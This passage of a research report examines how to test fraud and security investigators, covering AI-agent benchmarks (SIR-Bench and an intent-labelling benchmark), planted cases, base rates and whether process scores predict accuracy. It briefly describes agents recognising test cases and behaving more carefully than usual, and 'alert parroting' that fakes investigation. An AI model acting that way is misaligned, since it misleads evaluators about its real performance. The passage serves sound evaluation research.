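All of these experiments tested people looking at images. An AI agent that starts each case afresh can't get bored or notice that the last hundred users were innocent. But its training or instructions may still lead it to expect fraud to be common or rare, and a tester could check for this by varying what the instructions say about how common fraud is.

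### Replaying real attacks

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, built 794 cases to test AI agents that investigate security alerts in cloud computing. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and started from 129 patterns in its records of past incidents. To make an attack case, they:

1. rebuilt a customer's system, with similar accounts, files and permissions
2. attacked it from an outside account, so that the system produced genuine logs
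3. matched the steps of the attack to the log entries they left, to get a list of what a thorough investigator should find.

An AI model then wrote variations on each case, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, in which something harmless looks like an attack, such as an administrator doing legitimate work or a file store its owner made public on purpose.

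Five engineers labelled the cases, with one labelling each case and a second reviewing it. They agreed on whether it was an attack 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Their lists of what an investigator should discover overlapped by 81% on average. The kappa may overstate their agreement, because a reviewer who can see a colleague's label is more likely to agree with it. The paper also gives the same agreement rate and kappa for a different task, scoring the agents' reports, so one pair may be a mistake.

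An agent can appear to have investigated by rewording the alert, which Begimher and colleagues call alert parroting. If an alert says that someone stole a login, repeating this earns no extra credit, but finding out that the thief used the login to copy files to an outside address does. A finding counts as new only if it wasn't in the alert, is independent evidence and required the agent to query a tool. To check whether an agent made a finding on the engineers' list, a program measures how many words the agent's description and the list's description share in the same order. Its results matched human judgments 91.3% of the time. But the test is crude, because "the thief copied the files" and "the thief never copied the files" share nearly all their words.

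The researchers tested only their own agent. It caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. In the attack cases, it made an average of 5.67 new findings, or 41.9% of those on the engineers' lists, so it usually reached the right verdict with less than half the evidence.

These totals don't match the paper's breakdown by type of attack, which implies that the agent dismissed about 69% of false alarms and made about 34% of the new findings. The figure for attacks caught does match. The paper also reports more cases with at least five new findings than with at least three, which is impossible.

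The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it labeled 52% of the harmless cases as attacks. The logs don't show what happens inside a machine, so the agent often had little evidence and seems to have assumed an attack. "Indeterminate" might have been a better verdict, but SIR-Bench allows only "attack" or "false alarm".

### Fixing the label before writing the case

Whether a request is suspicious can depend on whom the user is asking. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, built a benchmark around this in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. Each case is a conversation with one of 35 invented AI agents, and it has one of four labels:

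- benign: the request fits the agent's purpose
- out of scope: the request doesn't fit, but the user isn't trying to misuse the agent
- abusive: the user is deliberately trying to turn the agent to another purpose, without attacking it
- malicious: someone is attacking, for example to steal data.

"Out of scope" and "abusive" differ only in what the user intends. How to classify a request also depends on the agent's job. Analysing text written to hijack AI models is normal work for a security agent but not for a travel planner. A request for a fake bank login page could be benign if the agent's job is to run phishing tests, but abusive if the user is trying to get the page from a travel planner.

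A program first fixes the agent, the action, the label and the difficulty of each case. An AI model, GPT-5.4, then writes a conversation to fit. If the model wrote the conversation first and labelled it afterwards, the "known answer" would be only the model's judgment. A second model checks whether each conversation fits its label, and the researchers discard those that don't. This left 887 of 1,000 candidates. The researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and judged 98 of the labels correct.

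Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then worked out the labels. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the model found with the share of its uses of that label that were right. The average F1 was 43% when the model saw only the conversation, and 45% when it also saw the agent's instructions and the company's policies. It rose to 79% when the model instead saw a structured summary of what the agent was for. The biggest gain was on out-of-scope requests, from 8% to 76%. However, the model that checked the conversations also wrote the summaries, which may have biased the test towards the summaries.

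### What carries over to real cases

Discarding unclear conversations leaves clearer cases than an investigator would see in practice. Copty and colleagues discarded 65 of 250 malicious candidates but only 13 of 250 benign ones. Some of the 65 were presumably badly written, but others may have been ambiguous, as real malicious conversations often are.

These conversations also have no human intent behind them. "Abusive" means that a program told GPT-5.4 to write an abusive request. Even a person playing a fraudster intends to help with a test, not to steal, and may not hesitate or change their mind as a real fraudster would. Genuinely innocent cases are easier to plant, because a company could recruit real security testers, confirm their contracts and have them use their accounts as usual.

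The answer to a planted case also depends on the designer's idea of malice. One real fraud began with a friendly message about golf, which few designers would have thought to plant. Planted cases can't establish how many honest phishing testers write to outside addresses. Unless the designer has counted real lists, the rate in the planted cases is a guess, and investigators score better when they share it. An investigator who assumes 5% will outscore one who assumes 1% if the designer put outside addresses on 5% of honest testers' lists, but will score worse if the designer chose 1%.

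An AI agent may recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. Houston's analysts spotted about 6% of their planted cases from small clues, and an agent that reads every file may notice other clues, such as an account with no history or an employer with no website. Copty and colleagues don't report checking for this, and Begimher and colleagues leave the gaming of tests to future work. A tester could ask another AI model to sort a mixture of planted and real cases. If the model does better than chance, the agent may be able to tell them apart too.

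### How precision falls when malice is rare

The mix of cases also changes precision, the share of accusations that are correct. Suppose an investigator has the overall rates from SIR-Bench, catching 97.1% of malicious accounts and accusing 26.6% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 accounts.

| Malicious accounts | Malicious accounts caught | Harmless accounts accused | Precision |
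|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,855 | 1,330 | 78% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 971 | 2,394 | 29% |
| 100 (1%) | 97 | 2,633 | 3.6% |

The investigator is equally skilled in every row. But when only 1% of accounts are malicious, the investigator accuses 27 harmless users for every malicious user caught. Catching all 100 malicious accounts would raise precision only to 3.7%. For half of the accusations to be correct, the investigator would have to accuse no more than about 1% of harmless users.

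To be fairly confident that an investigator falsely accuses fewer than 1% of harmless users, a tester needs roughly 300 harmless cases with no false accusations. An investigator who accuses 1% of harmless users has about a 5% chance of getting through that many without accusing anyone.

Precision may not fall this far in practice. The harmless cases in SIR-Bench looked suspicious enough to set off an alert, and most ordinary accounts would be easier to clear. Precision also depends on the base rate among accounts that reach the investigator, which should be higher than the rate among all users. A company that doesn't know this rate can calculate precision for several plausible values.

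### What a sound programme would include

A good set of planted cases includes some where an innocent person looks guilty, some where a guilty person looks innocent, and some that nobody could settle from the evidence. The phishing account could supply several of these. Each version below starts with the same claim of authorisation, outside addresses and company card, so an investigator who looks no further can't tell the versions apart.

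| What the investigator can find out | Best verdict |
|---|---|
| The employer confirms the test and says that the outside addresses belong to its contractors | Authorised testing |
| The employer has never heard of the user, and the card's owner has reported it stolen | Fraud |
| The employer confirms the test but can't explain the outside addresses | Indeterminate |

Someone has to play the employer in a planted case and answer the investigator's emails. Houston's quality staff similarly warn the officer whose name they have borrowed, in case an analyst calls with questions. The team that plants the cases should be separate from the investigators and submit the cases through the normal queue. It also has to intercept any referral before it reaches the police.

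Most of the planted accounts should be innocent, as most real ones probably are. But if a company reviews 1,000 accounts a month, plants another 50 and makes 1% of those malicious, it will plant only one malicious account every two months. At that rate, it would take years to learn what share of malicious accounts the reviewers miss. An AI agent can be tested separately on hundreds of extra malicious cases, but human reviewers can't work through that many. The company may therefore have to plant more malicious accounts than is realistic for them and accept that they will look somewhat better than they are.

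The answer key needs checking too. When Houston's analysts reported unexpected results, it was because the quality staff had prepared the case incorrectly. In one case, the staff had contaminated a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine, and the analyst found methamphetamine in it. The tester should also recheck some cases where the investigator agreed with the key, since checking only the disagreements would inflate the score.

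The designs also need to change over time, or investigators will learn the designer's habits. New designs can come from real cases that fooled reviewers and later came to light, and from outsiders who have investigated fraud elsewhere. The company should keep some designs out of training to test whether its investigators have become better at the work or only at the kinds of cases they have practised on.

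## Do investigations that score well reach more accurate conclusions?

Graders who score an investigation's process usually assume that well-reasoned verdicts are right more often than badly reasoned ones. This could be false, because a rubric may reward habits that make a report longer and tidier without making its verdict more likely to be true. Researchers can check the assumption only on questions whose answers are known, so most of the evidence comes from puzzles and forecasts of world events.

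### What the intelligence standards assume

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, examine how well ODNI can check other agencies' reports. They identify three assumptions behind the claim that ICD 203 improves analysis:

1. Different people can apply the standards consistently.
2. The standards capture good reasoning.
3. Good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

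They tested the first two by having postgraduate students in London score reports on invented problems. In one experiment, 41 students had half an hour to read ODNI's rubric and then scored reports alone. In another, 36 other students also spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a practice report. They measured the quality of each report's reasoning by the average score it had received from experts on the University of Melbourne team, who knew the problems well. The table shows how closely the students' scores correlated with the experts'.

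| How the researchers combined the standards | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Giving evidence and reasoning more weight | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Practice probably helps, but the experiments can't show by how much. The second experiment used only 13 reports. If each report counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also picked those 13 because the first group of students disagreed most about them, and scores for reports chosen that way would probably have improved somewhat even without practice.

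Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman left the third assumption, that outstanding tradecraft is linked to accuracy, for a later study. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, had already called the agencies' reliance on it "a massive institutional bet". Marcoci and his colleagues cite a historian who said that a few studies had found such a link, but they could not obtain those studies. They also thought that the agencies would have to agree on what accuracy means before anyone could test the link. That seems too cautious, since researchers can choose a measure of accuracy and test the link with it.

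### Do better arguments support better answers?

Later work from the same research programme, CREATE, came closer to testing the third assumption. CREATE belonged to IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, and developed tools to help groups of analysts reason better.

In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues collected 279 written arguments from teams working on problems with known answers, such as logic questions, finding where a photograph was taken, and guessing the number of sweets in a jar. Raters read two arguments about the same problem and chose the better-reasoned one. They did not use ODNI's rubric and were not told which answers were right.

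When one answer was more accurate than the other, 218 novices preferred the argument for it 62% of the time. Six experts, who had taught logic, did so 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The experts judged only nine of the problems, and on those the gap was slightly smaller, at 76% to 66%. Results also varied a great deal from problem to problem:

| Problem | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
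| Criticising an argument | 87% | 96% |
| Drawing conclusions from syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Locating a photograph | 60% | 65% |
| Updating a probability on new evidence | 52% | 44% |

The probability problem most resembles an investigation of intent, and the experts rating answers to it did no better than chance. Only 7% of those answers were correct, so the raters were mostly comparing one wrong answer with another. Still, the result suggests that people can recognise a sound argument in logic but fail to recognise one about uncertain evidence.

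The higher figures probably overstate how well graders would do on real investigations. An expert who can solve a logic question will see what is wrong with an argument for the wrong answer, but a grader of the phishing case can't work out what the user intended, and so has to judge the reasoning without knowing the right answer.

Longer arguments also tended to be more accurate. The share of comparisons that an argument won correlated with accuracy at 0.41 for experts and 0.34 for novices, while word count correlated at 0.27. The researchers trained a statistical model to rate arguments from 121 features of the text. It predicted accuracy better than word count did for new arguments about familiar problems, but struggled to match word count on unfamiliar problems. A rubric that works for payment fraud may likewise be of little use to a company judging investigations into threats of violence.

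### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting is closer to investigation because nobody knows the answer when the grader reads the reasoning. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the explanations people gave for their forecasts in two sets of tournaments. One set, in 2019, involved 485 paid online workers. The other ran from 2010 to 2015 and included "superforecasters", chosen for their earlier accuracy.

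The two features that best predicted accuracy were the use of comparison classes and dialectical complexity. Using a comparison class means asking how often similar events have happened before. For example, on whether North Korea would soon test a missile, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last comparable launch was in 2017. Another did not, and wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths when he feels ignored. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting considerations instead of giving reasons for only one side.

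| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 | Correlation with accuracy, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These links are real but modest. Of two forecasters picked at random, the one who used more comparison classes would be more accurate about 60% of the time if the correlation is 0.32, and about 56% of the time if it is 0.18. These figures also rest on averages of at least ten explanations per forecaster, so a grader would learn less from a single report.

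The higher correlations in the earlier tournaments may partly reflect how those tournaments worked. Some forecasters, including the superforecasters, were trained to use comparison classes. The superforecasters were also the most accurate group and wrote the longest explanations, so anything typical of them would correlate with accuracy, whether or not it improved accuracy.

The results give some support to ODNI's standard on alternatives, since an analyst who takes rival explanations seriously will write with more dialectical complexity. They give less support to rewarding cautious language, which predicted accuracy in only one of the two sets of tournaments.

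Comparison classes are harder to use for judging intent than for forecasting events such as missile launches, where forecasters can look up past cases. An investigator can't look up how many past users with outside addresses on their lists were honest unless somebody established what those users intended.

Graders should also be wary of what investigators report about their own methods. In the final year of the earlier tournaments, forecasters ticked a box to say they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what the forecasters wrote.

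### When people write for the score

A score that predicts accuracy may stop doing so once people try to raise it. The forecasting tournament run by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues offers a test, since it held some people accountable for their accuracy and others for their reasoning. The appendix to their paper, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, describes how other forecasters rated the usefulness of 9,812 explanations without knowing how accurate the writers were.

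Writers with higher ratings tended to be more accurate (the correlation between ratings and forecasting error was −0.27). But writers held accountable for their reasoning received higher ratings and made worse forecasts than those held accountable for their accuracy. Their ratings were higher largely because they wrote more and reported using more of the practices they had been taught.

The ratings helped somewhat to identify good forecasters, but a rule that encouraged people to earn high ratings did not produce the best forecasts. A company that grades its investigators privately may therefore learn more from the scores than one that pays bonuses for them.

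Process scores and accuracy also diverged in MIRAGE and CliniCARE-Bench, the tests of AI agents. But both benchmarks compare the agents' conclusions with an answer key prepared in advance, so they are more like the CREATE puzzles than like forecasts.

### How a Canadian agency checked its forecasts

An agency can check some judgments against later events instead of relying on process scores. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe how one division of the Canadian government did this. From 2005 to 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa gave numerical probabilities for about two-thirds of their forecasts in internal drafts, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely". They gave no number to forecasts that depended on another event happening first, or to those with vague wording such as "might". Two experts from outside the division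 later worked out what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who gave the overall frequency of the predicted events as every forecast would have scored 0.24.

The analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes calculated that making their forecasts more extreme, such as changing 75% to 90%, would have reduced the typical gap between forecasts and how often events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might help less with new ones. Process grading would probably have missed this excess caution, because a rater who reads "75%" and sees good reasons for doubt cannot tell that events given that figure nearly always happen.

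In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubt that the questions were hard. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half were nearly perfect. Experts had rated each question's difficulty after the event, when hindsight could affect their ratings. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and found that the analysts did just as well on the key judgments in their reports. This only partly answers the objection, since an important question can still be easy.

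Other agencies could copy the method, though most don't track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. The agencies' analysts wouldn't need to state their forecasts as numbers. MITRE, a US research organisation, scored ten intelligence products that expressed their forecasts in words, and found that the predicted events happened more often when the wording was more certain.

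The Canadian method works less well for judgments about intent. About a quarter of the judgments in the reports were explanations, such as why something had happened, and Mandel and Barnes left those out. "This user is a fraudster" is also an explanation, but an investigator can add forecasts that follow from it, such as a 40% chance that the card's owner will dispute the payment within 90 days. The company could check hundreds of these forecasts without learning what any user intended.

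Mandel and Barnes did not grade the reasoning in the reports, so their results don't show whether the best-argued forecasts were the most accurate.

### Is accuracy the only reason to grade the process?

One reading of the evidence is that process scores are a weak proxy for accuracy. Most correlations between the two are about 0.2 to 0.4, word count alone achieves a good part of that correlation, and people can raise their process scores without forecasting more accurately. On this view, a company should use process scores only when it can't learn the outcomes, and should not use them to rank its investigators.

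A small correlation can still matter. Suppose half of a company's reports score well and reach the right verdict 75% of the time, while the other half do so 60% of the time. The correlation between a good score and a correct verdict is only 0.16, yet the low-scoring reports reach 60% more wrong verdicts. The company could reasonably send those reports to a second investigator.

The other reading is that process scores are useful even if they are weak evidence of accuracy. An investigator treats an honest phishing tester more fairly by writing to their employer before closing their account. Written reasons also give the tester something specific to appeal against, and help a manager find out who made a mistake. Colleagues can learn from them too, as other forecasters did in the tournament.

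The argument from fairness seems the strongest of these, because a user deserves a hearing whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate. However, it supports requiring certain steps more than giving a detailed score. The argument from learning still depends on accuracy, since a clear explanation of a mistaken theory would mislead its readers.

Process scores can also weaken accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues note that people who follow approved practice have an excuse when they get things wrong. A company, for example, could answer a complaint about a wrongful ban by pointing to the investigator's high score. Tetlock and Mellers argue that measuring accuracy would make intelligence agencies more accountable, because politicians of different parties would have more reason to trust that nobody had slanted the estimates.

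A company can accept much of both readings. It can require investigators to contact the employer because that is fair to the user, and still not treat a high score as good evidence that the verdict is correct.

### A direct test

How well process scores predict accuracy is something a company or agency could find out. It would need to score investigations before anyone knew the outcomes, then wait:

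1. Choose cases whose outcomes will become known whatever the investigators decide, such as suspicious payments that a bank has already let through.
2. Give each case to two investigators who work separately, and ask each for a probability of fraud.
3. Have at least three graders score every report without knowing who wrote it. Each grader also writes down their own probability of fraud.
4. Seal the scores with somebody outside the team.
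5. When the outcomes arrive, have people who have seen neither the reports nor the scores record them.
6. Check whether the better-scored report in each pair gave the more accurate probability.

The seal helps prevent hindsight bias. Scoring the old Canadian reports now would be quicker, but graders might remember how the events turned out. Assigning two investigators to each case controls for how hard the case is, since an easy case may produce both a tidy report and a correct verdict.

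The company needs the graders' own probabilities because graders may give higher marks to reports they agree with. If that is the only reason the scores predict accuracy, the company could skip the rubric and ask the graders what they think. The scores should also predict accuracy better than report length does.

If better-scored reports are right 75% of the time and worse-scored ones 60%, a study would need roughly 155 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures are 70% and 65%, it would need about 1,400 of each. A bank could collect that many, but a team that investigates threats of violence probably could not.

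The company would then need an experiment to find out whether raising the scores makes verdicts more accurate. It could train a random half of its investigators on the rubric and compare the two halves' accuracy on new cases. As in the forecasting tournament, the trained half might score higher without reaching more accurate verdicts.

Even a clear result would apply most safely to cases like those in the study. Frauds that victims report within weeks may differ from the phishing account, where no victim ever comes forward. The company could repeat the study with planted cases built to resemble its unresolved ones and see whether the scores still predict which investigators are right.
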